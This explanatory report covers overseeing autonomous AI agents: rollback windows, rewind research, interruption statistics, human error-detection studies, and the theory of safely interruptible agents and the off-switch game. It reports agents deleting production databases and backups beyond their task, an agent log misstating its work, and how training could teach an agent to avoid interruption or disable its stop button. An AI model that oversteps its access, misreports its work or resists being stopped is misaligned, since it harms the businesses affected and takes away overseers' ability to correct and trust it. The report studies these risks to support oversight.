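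| By default, it deletes a session's snapshots about 30 days after the session last saved one | A later rewind may restore nothing, unless the user has set a longer period |
| It doesn't track changes made by shell commands | A file that the agent removed with a command stays missing |
| It doesn't capture most edits by sub-agents | The user has to reverse them with Git, a system that records versions of files |
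| It normally ignores edits made by hand or by other sessions | Those edits stay, unless they affect files that the session also changed |

An agent that works all night on one prompt has only one checkpoint, taken before it started. Rewinding to it removes all of the night's tracked edits, good and bad, but leaves changes made by shell commands and most sub-agents. This can leave the project in a mix of old and new that never existed before. Anthropic advises users to keep using version control, such as Git, for permanent history.

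In Anthropic's toolkit for developers, rewinding the files leaves the conversation intact. The model still has a record of making edits that are no longer in the files, so it's worth telling it about the rewind before it continues.

### The recovery window

A recovery window is the period during which someone can still undo a change. If the window has length *W*, counted from the change itself, the supervisor can undo the change only if:

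*time to detect + time to decide + time to restore ≤ W*

In the kronor example, the agent issues the first wrong payment order at 10:15 p.m. and the bank settles it at 5 a.m., so *W* is six hours and 45 minutes. A supervisor who notices at 1 a.m. has four hours left to decide and withdraw the orders, but one who reads the summary at 8 a.m. is three hours too late.

Detection is often the slow part. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failed runs by teams of agents and found that the error typically entered 18% of the way through. The median gap before it became visible was 67% of the run's length. In a ten-hour night at the wholesaler, an error made shortly before midnight would show up around half past six, after the bank has settled. These times are only an illustration, because the runs studied were mostly short question-answering tasks and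 were annotated by an AI model. More worryingly, 72% of the runs already contained evidence against the error before they failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it.

For backups, the window also depends on how often the system makes them. If it makes one every *p* days and keeps each for *R* days, the last clean backup may be *p* days old when the error occurs. That guarantees only *R − p* days in which to restore it. The table applies this to the schedules in *Backups*, documentation from the cloud hosting company Railway, and includes two other documented windows.

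| What someone wants to restore | How long the copy lasts | Guaranteed window after an error |
|---|---|---|
| Data from a daily Railway backup | 6 days | 5 days |
| Data from a weekly Railway backup | 27 days | 20 days |
| Data from a monthly Railway backup | 89 days | 59 days |
| A storage volume deleted on Railway | 48 hours | 48 hours |
| A file edited by Claude Code | About 30 days after the session's last snapshot | None for shell commands and most sub-agents |

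The wholesaler needs a similar list for its own mailbox, shared files, code host, and card and bank payments. The person who writes it should check the settings the company actually uses, and whether a deletion by software can be undone for as long as a deletion by hand.

Someone who finds an error shortly before a backup expires should copy the backup first, so that the company has more time to decide what to do and to restore the data. The window for withdrawing a payment order can't be extended this way, so the supervisor has to finish the withdrawal before it closes.

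### Two deleted databases

In February 2026, Claude Code destroyed the live systems behind an online course platform while an engineer, Alexey Grigorev, was using it to move a website. It did so through Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud systems according to a file listing what exists. Grigorev describes the incident in detail in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*.

Grigorev had changed computers and left that file behind, so Terraform started creating duplicates of everything. He stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. He then gave the agent an archive from the old computer and didn't notice that the agent had replaced the current list with the old one, which included the course platform. The agent proposed having Terraform delete everything on its list, and Grigorev let it because that seemed a cleaner way to remove the duplicates.

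The command also deleted the automatic backups. Grigorev noticed quickly because the site was down, and contacted Amazon, the cloud provider, within about an hour. Amazon's staff found a snapshot that wasn't visible in his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table contained 1,943,200 rows. Fortune also reports the deletion and the recovery with Amazon's help.

Grigorev's own recovery window was effectively zero, and he recovered his data from a copy he hadn't known about. He has since set up backups that Terraform doesn't manage, and every night the system restores one into a new database and runs a query to check that it works. Agents no longer run Terraform commands for him.

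The other case came in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (Jacobs, 2026), an agent in the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The agent assumed that the volume belonged only to the test environment, but the volume held the live database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), a post on Railway's blog, reproduces the command, a single web request with an access token.

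PocketOS still had a three-month-old backup. Its founder began rebuilding the missing bookings by hand from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails in other companies' systems. Railway later recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware.

Until then, Railway customers had 48 hours to reverse a deletion made on its website, but could not reverse the same deletion if software had requested it. Railway has since extended the 48-hour period to deletions requested by software. The difference had already affected another customer that month. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained that a deletion requested by software on 13 April was immediate and permanent.

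Recovery also depends on the kind of deletion. A customer who had deleted a group of tables inside a running database asked Railway for the same help PocketOS had received. The reply, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, was that the cases were very different because Railway's safeguards covered the deletion of a whole volume. So neither recovery is a good reason to rely on a provider's hidden copies.

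### An error found after nine days

Suppose the invoice agent is tidying the supplier list one Monday night and replaces the negotiated payment terms of 60 suppliers with a standard 30 days. It saves a note that all suppliers have these terms, and the correspondence sub-agent confirms them to eight suppliers by email. Over the following nights, the invoice agent pays 12 invoices, worth 90,000 euros, without the agreed 2% discount. A supplier asks about the email nine days after the change.

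Suppose the ledger has Railway's backup schedule, with daily backups and weekly Sunday backups, both taken at noon. The oldest surviving daily backup is from Thursday, so all the daily backups contain the wrong terms. The weekly backup from the day before the error is about ten days old and will be kept for another 17 days. The company can meet the recovery condition for the ledger, but it missed the one for the payments long ago.

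| What the error changed | Way back after nine days |
|---|---|
| The note in the agent's memory | Delete it, along with any summary that repeats it |
| The terms of 60 suppliers in the ledger | Copy the old terms from the weekly backup |
| Twelve payments without the discount | Ask the suppliers for 1,800 euros in refunds or credit notes |
| Emails to eight suppliers | Send corrections |

Restoring the whole ledger from the weekly backup would do more harm than the error did. The agent has completed ten runs since that Sunday's backup, at 20 invoices a night, so the ledger would lose its record of about 200 payments. The next run could then pay them all again. Restoring the backup would also delete everything colleagues have entered by hand since then.

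It's much better to restore the backup as a separate copy and take only the payment terms from it. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* explains that its ordinary backups restore to the same service. Point-in-time recovery instead creates a separate copy of the database as it stood at a chosen moment. If the wholesaler had that feature and its recovery window reached back nine days, someone could restore a copy from the minute before the agent changed the terms.

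Copying only the terms can still overwrite valid changes made since the error. Suppose a colleague has since negotiated new terms with three of the 60 suppliers. Restoring all 60 entries would erase the new terms, so someone has to look for entries that changed again after the agent's edit. That leaves 57 entries to restore automatically and three to leave as they are.

### When nobody knows whether an action happened

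A rollback is also harder when the bank's reply is lost, because the supervisor can't withdraw the payment or safely repeat it without knowing whether it went through.

*Safe to Resume?* (2026) recommends durable records that link the agent's progress to what has happened outside it, because changing when the agent saves its progress doesn't settle whether it can safely resume.

Idempotency keys help only if the agent reuses the same key, which a restored agent may not do. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by returning an agent to a checkpoint from before an action that had already succeeded. The agent repeated the action in all ten trials, while ten runs without a restoration produced no duplicates. The model had rewritten the request with a new reference number, so the simulated service treated it as new.

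The supervisor or the harness should therefore check the service's own record before repeating anything:

1. Mark the payment as "unknown" and hold every action that depends on it, such as the email to the supplier.
2. Search the bank's records by supplier, amount and invoice number as well as by the agent's reference.
3. If the payment is there, save the bank's reference and continue from that point.
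4. If it isn't there, wait and search again, because the bank may still be processing the request.
5. Once the bank confirms that it has no such order, send the request again with the original key.

If the service has no searchable record, a person has to ask the recipient.

Zheng and colleagues propose automating part of this. Their design logs every irreversible action, and after a restoration a second model compares each new request with the log. If the purpose is the same, the agent gets the saved result and the action is not repeated. If the recipient or another important detail has changed, the software blocks the request until someone explicitly chooses a new course. They had not built the system when they published the design, and the second model could make mistakes.

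A restored agent may also regain a single-use approval it has already used. The rollback erases the agent's record of that use, so the service that accepts approvals has to keep its own list of used ones.

### Letting the agent rewind itself

So far a person has started each rollback. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, give that choice to the agent, which can return to an earlier point when it gets stuck:

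1. Before each reply from the model, the software saves the agent's context and the state of its working folder.
2. When the agent suspects that it has gone wrong, it can ask for a list of up to 80 earlier points.
3. It chooses one and writes a note about what it tried and what to avoid.
4. The software restores both the context and the files to that point, then adds the note.
5. The agent continues from there. The software takes earlier tool results from its log instead of running the tools again, so it doesn't repeat their side effects.

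The researchers tested this on 82 engineering assignments they had designed, each with a hidden list of requirements. After each failed submission, the agent learned which requirement it had failed first.

| Method | Tasks completed, GPT-5.4 | Tasks completed, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Start again with notes from earlier attempts | 78.0% | 43.1% |
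| Continue, with a second model reviewing each action | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

With the smaller model, the advantage over starting again could be due to chance. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark the researchers didn't create, AgentRewind completed 83.1% of tasks, compared with 78.7% for continuing.

Rewinding can undo an agent's mistake while keeping its earlier work. In one assignment, an agent had to repair a software library and catalogue some image files, including six that were broken on purpose and had to stay that way. It ran the cataloguing program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. An agent that carried on tried to recreate them but couldn't reproduce their exact contents. Agents that started again got the files back but lost the finished repairs, and failed in all 26 attempts. AgentRewind returned to the moment before the program ran,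 kept the repairs and completed the task.

Without rewinding, GPT-5.4's success rate was 62.2%. It fell to 43.9% when the software restored the context but not the files, and to 51.2% when it restored both but left out the note. It rose to 65.9% when the software restored the files but not the context.

These results may not carry over to the invoice agent. AgentRewind restores only files in the working folder, so it can't recall an email or a payment. It also benefits from a reliable checker that rejects bad work, whereas the wholesaler's systems would accept a payment in the wrong currency.

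Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, don't leave the decision to the agent alone. The agent can request a rollback, but a separate call to the same model reviews the run and decides. Reviews also happen on a schedule that depends on how urgent the last review judged the situation to be. With the default settings and an urgency *ρ* between 0 and 1, the next review comes after:

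*4 + (1 − ρ) × 4 steps*

A promising run therefore continues for up to eight steps, and a doubtful one for as few as four. If the reviewer decides to go back, the model first identifies the part of the run where the trouble probably began. It then looks in that part for the latest checkpoint before the cause of the failure appeared, to preserve as much work as possible.

The researchers tested the method on simulated household tasks, simulated science experiments and questions that require tools. Its average success rate with three different models was 47.0%, 69.4% and 76.5%, compared with 43.9%, 62.9% and 73.5% for the best alternative with each model. Rolling back more often evidently does not guarantee better results. In the science experiments, the method rolled back about once per task, while an earlier method, GA-Rollback, did so about three times. Yet for two of the three models, GA-Rollback's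 average across the three benchmarks was lower than that of an agent without any recovery system.

Yu and colleagues also prove that the best policy that is free to choose its rollback points does at least as well as the best policy restricted to, for example, full restarts, since the free policy can do anything the restricted one does. The proof doesn't show that a model will choose good rollback points.

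### What the agent should remember after a rewind

An agent that forgets everything about a failed attempt is likely to repeat it. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Yu and colleagues' science experiments also support keeping some memory. For one model, success was 69.4% with rollback alone, 70.5% with notes alone and 76.8% with both.

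Remembering too much causes a different problem, because some of what the agent learned is no longer true after the rollback. Yu and colleagues therefore keep the goal, general knowledge about the environment, what earlier attempts achieved, and why the last one failed. They leave out any description of the current state, which the agent has to take from the restored checkpoint.

For an agent that acts on the outside world, this list needs an addition. Suppose someone returns the invoice agent's context and the ledger to midnight, after the agent has paid a Swedish supplier the wrong amount and written to announce it:

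| What the agent knew before the rewind | What to do with it |
|---|---|
| The supplier bills in kronor | Keep it as a fact |
| The agent misread the amount because it didn't check the currency | Keep it as a lesson |
| The ledger lists the invoice as paid | Drop it, because the restored ledger lists it as open |
| The supplier has received an email with the wrong amount | Keep it as a current fact, because the rewind didn't recall the email |
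| The bank has the payment order in its batch | Keep it until the bank confirms a withdrawal |

The last two rows describe effects that the rollback did not reverse. The harness should compile these rows from the bank's and mail service's records and add them to the restored context before the agent takes its next step.

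## Do supervisors step in when it matters?

The forty wrong payment orders can still be removed from the batch if the head of accounts payable notices them before five in the morning. Usage records from coding agents show how often people step in during a run, but not how many errors they miss. Evidence on missed errors therefore has to come from experiments in which the researchers know where the errors are.

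### How often people interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code use from late 2025 to early 2026. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

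Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason, and did the same for 500,000 completed turns in which the agent stopped by itself. These were the most common reasons:

| Why people interrupt | Share | Why the agent stops itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
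| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

Many interruptions therefore have little to do with catching errors. If each reason for interrupting accounts for the same share of experienced users' interruptions, these users interrupt to add context or correct the agent in only about 3% of turns.

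### Is this active monitoring?

Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the figures also fit other explanations.

Someone who approves every action can correct the agent by refusing one. With automatic approval, they can only correct it during a turn by interrupting, so the extra interruptions may just replace refusals. Anthropic also reports the rates of automatic approval and interruption separately, so the interruptions could come largely from sessions where people still approve actions by hand. The company mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that the default settings at the time pushed new users towards manual approval.

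The experienced users may also have worked differently from the start, because they used the tool unusually heavily. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the increase in the same data, with a subheading that says experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The interruption rate nearly doubles with experience, but about 91% of turns still run without an interruption. Most of those turns probably don't need one, since the median turn lasts around 45 seconds.

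The interruption rate doesn't measure how many turns needed an interruption. Suppose 50 of a user's 1,000 turns go seriously wrong and the user interrupts 90. The rate is 9% whether those 90 include all the bad turns or none of them. An interruption can also come after the damage is done. Fewer interruptions aren't necessarily a bad sign. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

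These findings come from one company's product and rely on labels assigned by Claude, and privacy rules kept the researchers from checking the underlying sessions by hand. The study is good evidence that, as a group, people who approve less often still intervene, but it can't establish that they intervene at the right time.

### Most correction comes afterwards

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. These users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back after it had replied in 45.7%, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. The developers were early adopters. A language model labelled the pushback, but the gap is too large for a few doubtful labels to explain.

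Interviews suggest the same. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) asked 17 developers what they did before, during and after a run. They set limits, wrote standing instructions, planned the work with the agent and reviewed the results, but rarely watched the agent work. Most never deliberately read its reasoning. They noticed trouble from rough cues, such as a run taking unusually long. One developer had found that redirecting an agent didn't get it back on track, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

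This does not fit well with Anthropic's description of active monitoring. However, the interviews took place in July and August 2025, 12 of the 17 developers worked at one company, and they mostly gave their agents small tasks that needed little monitoring.

Correcting an agent afterwards works well enough for code that nobody has released yet, but not for payments that the bank has already settled.

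The interviewed developers also took shortcuts in their reviews. They treated the agent's plan as a record of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed the rest. In unfamiliar areas they tended to trust the agent, even though they were least able to spot its mistakes there. A reviewer who relied on the plan would miss the kronor error, because the invoice agent's plan did include currency conversion.

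Baumann and colleagues found that in sessions where the agent wrote at least 99% of the code saved to the project, developers kept 65% of what it produced, compared with 56% when they shared the writing with it. An automated scanner found about 3.8 times as many new security vulnerabilities per line in code from these sessions as in code that people wrote themselves. The kinds of project may differ, but the higher acceptance rate does not show that the code was better.

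### Checks that could not have found the error

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people catch an agent's mistakes. Thirty-six participants each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it contained a defect that made the supplied checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, the code was wrong but passed the checks. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

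Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a usable result (39%). Hardly anyone simply accepted the code:

| How far participants got | Silent defects, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did at least one check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
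| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two by different routes.

The largest loss came from checks that were too general. In one task the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not.

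The wholesaler's supervisor could make the same mistake by comparing the payment batch's total with the ledger's. The totals would match because the agent used the same wrong amounts in both. Checking a payment against the currency printed on the invoice would reveal the error.

Participants' confidence gave almost no warning that they had missed a defect. In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.12 for missed defects and 4.30 for fixed ones. Time was more informative, at 5.8 minutes for missed defects and 10.8 for fixed ones, though fixing the defect accounts for part of the difference.

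Supervisors who knew the subject did better. Self-described beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with agents made no measurable difference. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports a similar pattern in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4% of those led by novices in the subject and 15% of those led by experts still ended in success backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests. A model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so the two ratings may not be independent. Still, both studies suggest that knowing about invoices helps someone supervise the invoice agent more than knowing about agents does.

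The 39% isn't an estimate for ordinary work. The success rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, and one participant admitted to trying less hard because the tasks felt low-stakes.

### Errors in the agent's own record

The log a supervisor reads afterwards can also be wrong or leave out what matters. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. In their first study, 12 people ran three tasks at once. One participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping basket and believed it, but the basket contained two.

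Another task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent estimated the price for a child because it couldn't find it, and only three people noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Two people caught this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

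### What the agent's own questions can catch

An agent can stop to ask a question even when nobody is watching it. In Anthropic's autonomy study, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. But Baumann and colleagues report that agents rarely stop to ask. About 69% of their data also comes from Claude Code, so the results probably differ partly because the studies covered different users and used different ways of counting.

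Neither study shows whether agents ask about the things that later go wrong. An agent can only ask about what it is unsure of. The invoice agent might ask which of two bank accounts to use, but if it has confidently read kronor as euros, it has no reason to ask about the currency.

An agent could instead learn when its user is likely to step in. For *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), Huq, Wang and colleagues recorded 20 people doing 400 web tasks with an agent. People intervened to correct errors, to add preferences they hadn't stated, and to get the agent past page elements it couldn't handle. Some handed control back quickly, while others kept it until the end. The researchers trained models to predict these interventions and used the predictions to decide when a live agent should ask the user. Users rated the resulting agent 36.8% more useful.

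Usefulness is not error detection, though. The models learned from the moments when people stepped in, so they had no examples of errors that nobody noticed. One of the measures also penalises early warnings heavily. For each intervention, the timing score is:

*score = σ(c − 0.2 × Σd²) / σ(1), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)*

Here *c* is 1 if the model predicts the intervention at exactly the right step and 0 if it doesn't, and *d* is the number of steps by which each false alarm came early. A perfect prediction scores 1. A model that never predicts an intervention scores 0.68, while one that warns five steps early and again at the right step scores 0.02. This scoring may suit an assistant that must avoid bothering its user, but a supervisor would much rather have a warning five steps before a bad payment than no warning.

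### Which aids have passed a test

Researchers have tested only a few ways of helping people find errors:

| Aid | Result |
|---|---|
| List of requirements and assumptions, linked to the agent's record (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | People judged 77% of answers correctly, against 73% with the ordinary record |
| Flowchart of the agent's steps (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | People recognised 39% of wrong answers, against 65% with an early version of the list |
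| Visible failure with an explanation (Dissanayake and colleagues) | People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in the very next task, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between |
| Seeing the results of one's first three tasks (Dissanayake and colleagues) | Silent defects fixed rose from 28% to 51% |

None of these is a clear success. People found errors faster with the list, in 230 seconds instead of 271, but with 12 participants this could be chance. The list also raised people's average confidence in wrong answers they had accepted, from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7.

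The list also has a built-in weakness, because the researchers prepared it by hand from the agent's account and marked a requirement as met if the agent had recorded it as met, even when it wasn't. For the invoice agent, such a list would show a green tick beside "converted to euros".

The flowchart did badly because it showed a sensible series of steps, and participants often gave this as their reason for accepting a wrong answer. But each design used different tasks, so the comparison is rough.

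The effect of a visible failure seems to fade quickly, but the 1-in-11 figure comes from only six people. More encouragingly, people targeted their checks better in the second round, after seeing results, though they didn't check more often. There was no comparison group without feedback, so practice may explain part of the gain.

Other aids remain proposals. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest telling users what a passed check covers and which requirements nobody has tested. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest displaying how long an agent has been running and what it holds in memory, so users don't have to rely on rough cues. The first idea looks more promising because it addresses the step where most people in the Python experiment failed.

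For the wholesaler, it would mean showing both currencies in the morning summary as well as in approval requests. The harness should take the amounts from the invoice and the bank, because an agent that misread the currency would repeat the mistake in its own summary.

### When the action is faster than the person

Even a supervisor who recognises every error can be too slow. Someone following a run live has to read, notice the error, decide what to do and intervene before the agent's action commits.

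Supervisors who try to read everything an agent writes quickly fall behind. Anthropic found that each prompt to Claude Code led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output on average, which takes ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute. If the invoice agent wrote as much per action, its 600 nightly tool calls would produce 144,000 words, and the supervisor would have to read from 10 p.m. to 8 a.m. without a break.

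Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, observed people supervising an agent on web pages with 16 kinds of manipulative design, such as boxes ticked in advance. The supervisors avoided ten of the designs more often than people who did the tasks alone, and two less often. Both groups always avoided the other four. Part of the gain came from caution, as supervisors often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected.

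But supervising narrowed their attention to whatever the agent had chosen. One participant said they hadn't seen the other products. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, often missing actions because the screen changed so fast. They almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked them to, for example before placing an order. The testers in Anthropic's experiment, who approved most of the dangerous commands, were prompted far more often, which may explain the difference.

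How much time the wholesaler's supervisor has depends on the action:

| Action | Time before it commits | What can still prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment order issued at 10:15 p.m. | 6 hours 45 minutes | An alert followed by a withdrawal |
| Payment order issued at 4:55 a.m. | 5 minutes | An automatic hold, or a person already at the screen |
| Email to a supplier | Seconds at most | Approval beforehand, or delayed sending |

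Watching the agent doesn't protect against the email, and it would have helped little at PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds. Until the supervisor goes to bed at eleven, a ten-minute delay on outgoing mail would give them a fair chance to stop a message. After that, the delay would have to last until morning.

An alert works for most of the payments. The software could compare each order with the supplier's usual amounts and flag any that is more than five times as large. The kronor error would trigger an alert at the first wrong payment, at 10:15 p.m., while the supervisor is still awake. Later in the night, the supervisor might need 20 minutes to wake up and log in, ten to compare the order with the invoice, and ten to withdraw the order. An alert sent after 4:20 a.m. would therefore come too late, so the software should take the suspicious order out of the batch before alerting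 the supervisor.

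## Will an agent learn to avoid being interrupted?

If a developer trains an agent by rewarding finished work, any interruption that leaves work unfinished lowers the reward, so training favours behaviour that leads to fewer interruptions. Suppose the invoice agent earns a point in training for each invoice it pays, and supervisors often halt it over payments in foreign currencies. It could learn to skip those invoices, although nobody wanted that.

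*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot. The robot can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside, which the designers consider more important, for a reward of 1. But it rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, someone has to shut it down and bring it in, so it earns nothing. Carrying therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors. In the worst case, an agent could learn to disable its stop button.

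Orseau and Armstrong prove that an agent can end up avoiding interruptions by correctly maximising the reward it will actually receive given those interruptions.

### What "safely interruptible" means

A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions. Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy instead of an event in its surroundings. Their scheme has three parts:

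- *I(h)* expresses whether the history so far, *h*, calls for an interruption, for example because an operator has sent the stop signal.
- *π*ᴵᴺᵀ is the behaviour the interruption imposes, such as stopping all movement.
- *θₜ* caps the probability that the interruption takes effect at step *t*.

If the agent's own policy is *π*, it takes action *a* with probability:

*θₜ I(h) π*ᴵᴺᵀ*(a|h) + (1 − θₜ I(h)) π(a|h)*

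Under the definition, an agent is safely interruptible if the gap in expected reward between its own policy and the best possible policy for the task shrinks to zero over time. The gap is measured from the situations the interrupted agent has reached, assuming no further interruptions. This must hold for any *I* and any imposed behaviour, with some sequence of *θₜ* that rises to 1. Such an agent eventually acts as if nobody will interrupt it again. A weaker version requires only the average gap to shrink to zero.

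The cap exists because an agent that people always interrupt at the same point may never learn what happens after it. The cap also means that the stop button sometimes fails during training. Orseau and Armstrong show that one sufficient schedule is *θₜ = 1 − c/log t*, with a constant *c* of at most 1. With *c* = 1, the agent could ignore about 14% of stop signals at step 1,000 and still 7% at step one million. That failure rate may be acceptable in a simulator, but not for an agent connected to a bank.

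### Why Q-learning qualifies and Sarsa needs a change

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Both keep an estimate, *Q(s, a)*, of the future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

*Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′), taking the best available action a′*

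*Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), taking the action a′ that actually came next*

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the new state, and *γ* is a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

The difference is easier to see in a simplified warehouse where each attempt ends after one job and *γ* is 0.9. The agent earns nothing for going outside. It then earns 1 if it carries a box, or 0 if it is forced to shut down.

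| Method | Target for "go outside" in dry weather | Target when it rains | Average | Choice, if sorting is worth 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Go outside |
| Sarsa | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | Stay indoors |

The forced shutdown doesn't affect Q-learning's target, which uses the best action available. Sarsa's target uses the shutdown as if the robot had chosen it. Orseau and Armstrong's variant, Safe Sarsa, instead uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy. The robot would normally have carried the box, so the target returns to about 0.9.

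The proofs for both methods rely on strong assumptions. The environment must have a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and the next state may depend only on the current state and action. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often while gradually exploring less. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designers have chosen the right reward.

They prove the weaker property for an idealised agent that no computer could run, in every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. So great capability doesn't in itself rule out safe interruptibility. But all these results describe the limit of endless learning, so they don't guarantee how an agent will behave after, say, a thousand interruptions.

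### What carries over to language models

The theorems don't carry over directly to language models. Developers usually apply reinforcement learning to these models through policy search, which adjusts the model's behaviour directly instead of keeping a table of estimates. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible. A language model also can't visit every state repeatedly, since almost every long run is new.

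If training scores a halted run as a failure, it discourages whatever the agent did before the halt, whether or not that was wrong. Orseau and Armstrong warn that leaving halted runs out of the training data is likely to introduce another bias. For instance, if supervisors mostly halt runs that are going badly, the remaining runs make risky behaviour look better than it is. In a more careful approach suggested by Safe Sarsa, the training software records what a person imposed and doesn't score it as the agent's choice. Nobody has proved that this works for language models.

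Stopping the invoice agent doesn't by itself change the model, because the model isn't learning while it works. The stop can still affect later runs if the developer trains on records of the run or the agent saves a note about it. A note such as "runs with Swedish invoices get stopped" could steer the agent away from those invoices much as training would, so a supervisor who checks the agent's memory before a restart should look for such notes.

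Planned stops, by contrast, require preparation. Orseau and Armstrong point out that an agent interrupted for an hour at 2 a.m. every night should prepare so that the break does little harm. An agent that acts as if it will never be interrupted again has no reason to prepare. For the invoice agent, the harness can prepare instead by halting the run at a safe boundary and saving it.

### The off-switch game

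An agent that plans ahead might avoid being stopped even if it has never been stopped before, because most goals are harder to reach after a shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when such an agent does better by leaving its off switch alone.

In their game, the agent is considering an action and wants to maximise its value to the supervisor, but is unsure what that value is. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the supervisor decide. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, in thousands of euros:

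| The agent's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect supervisor | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |
| Defer to one who approves every good action but blocks only 13.6% of bad ones | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.864 × 20 | about −0.9 |

With a perfect supervisor, the agent's incentive to defer, *Δ*, is the smaller of two gains:

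*Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)}*

*U* is the value of the action. The first gain is the value deferring adds over switching off, here 10 × 0.6 = 6. The second is the loss deferring avoids compared with acting unasked, here 20 × 0.4 = 8. Neither can be negative, so the agent never gains by disabling the switch. If the agent is certain that the action is good, the second gain is zero, and deferring is no better than acting unasked.

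The last row is only an illustration, using the refusal rate of Anthropic's testers. With these payoffs, a supervisor has to block more than a quarter of bad actions before deferring is better than switching off. In this row, deferring is still better than acting unasked, but switching off is better than both, so the agent would do nothing, which is useless but safe.

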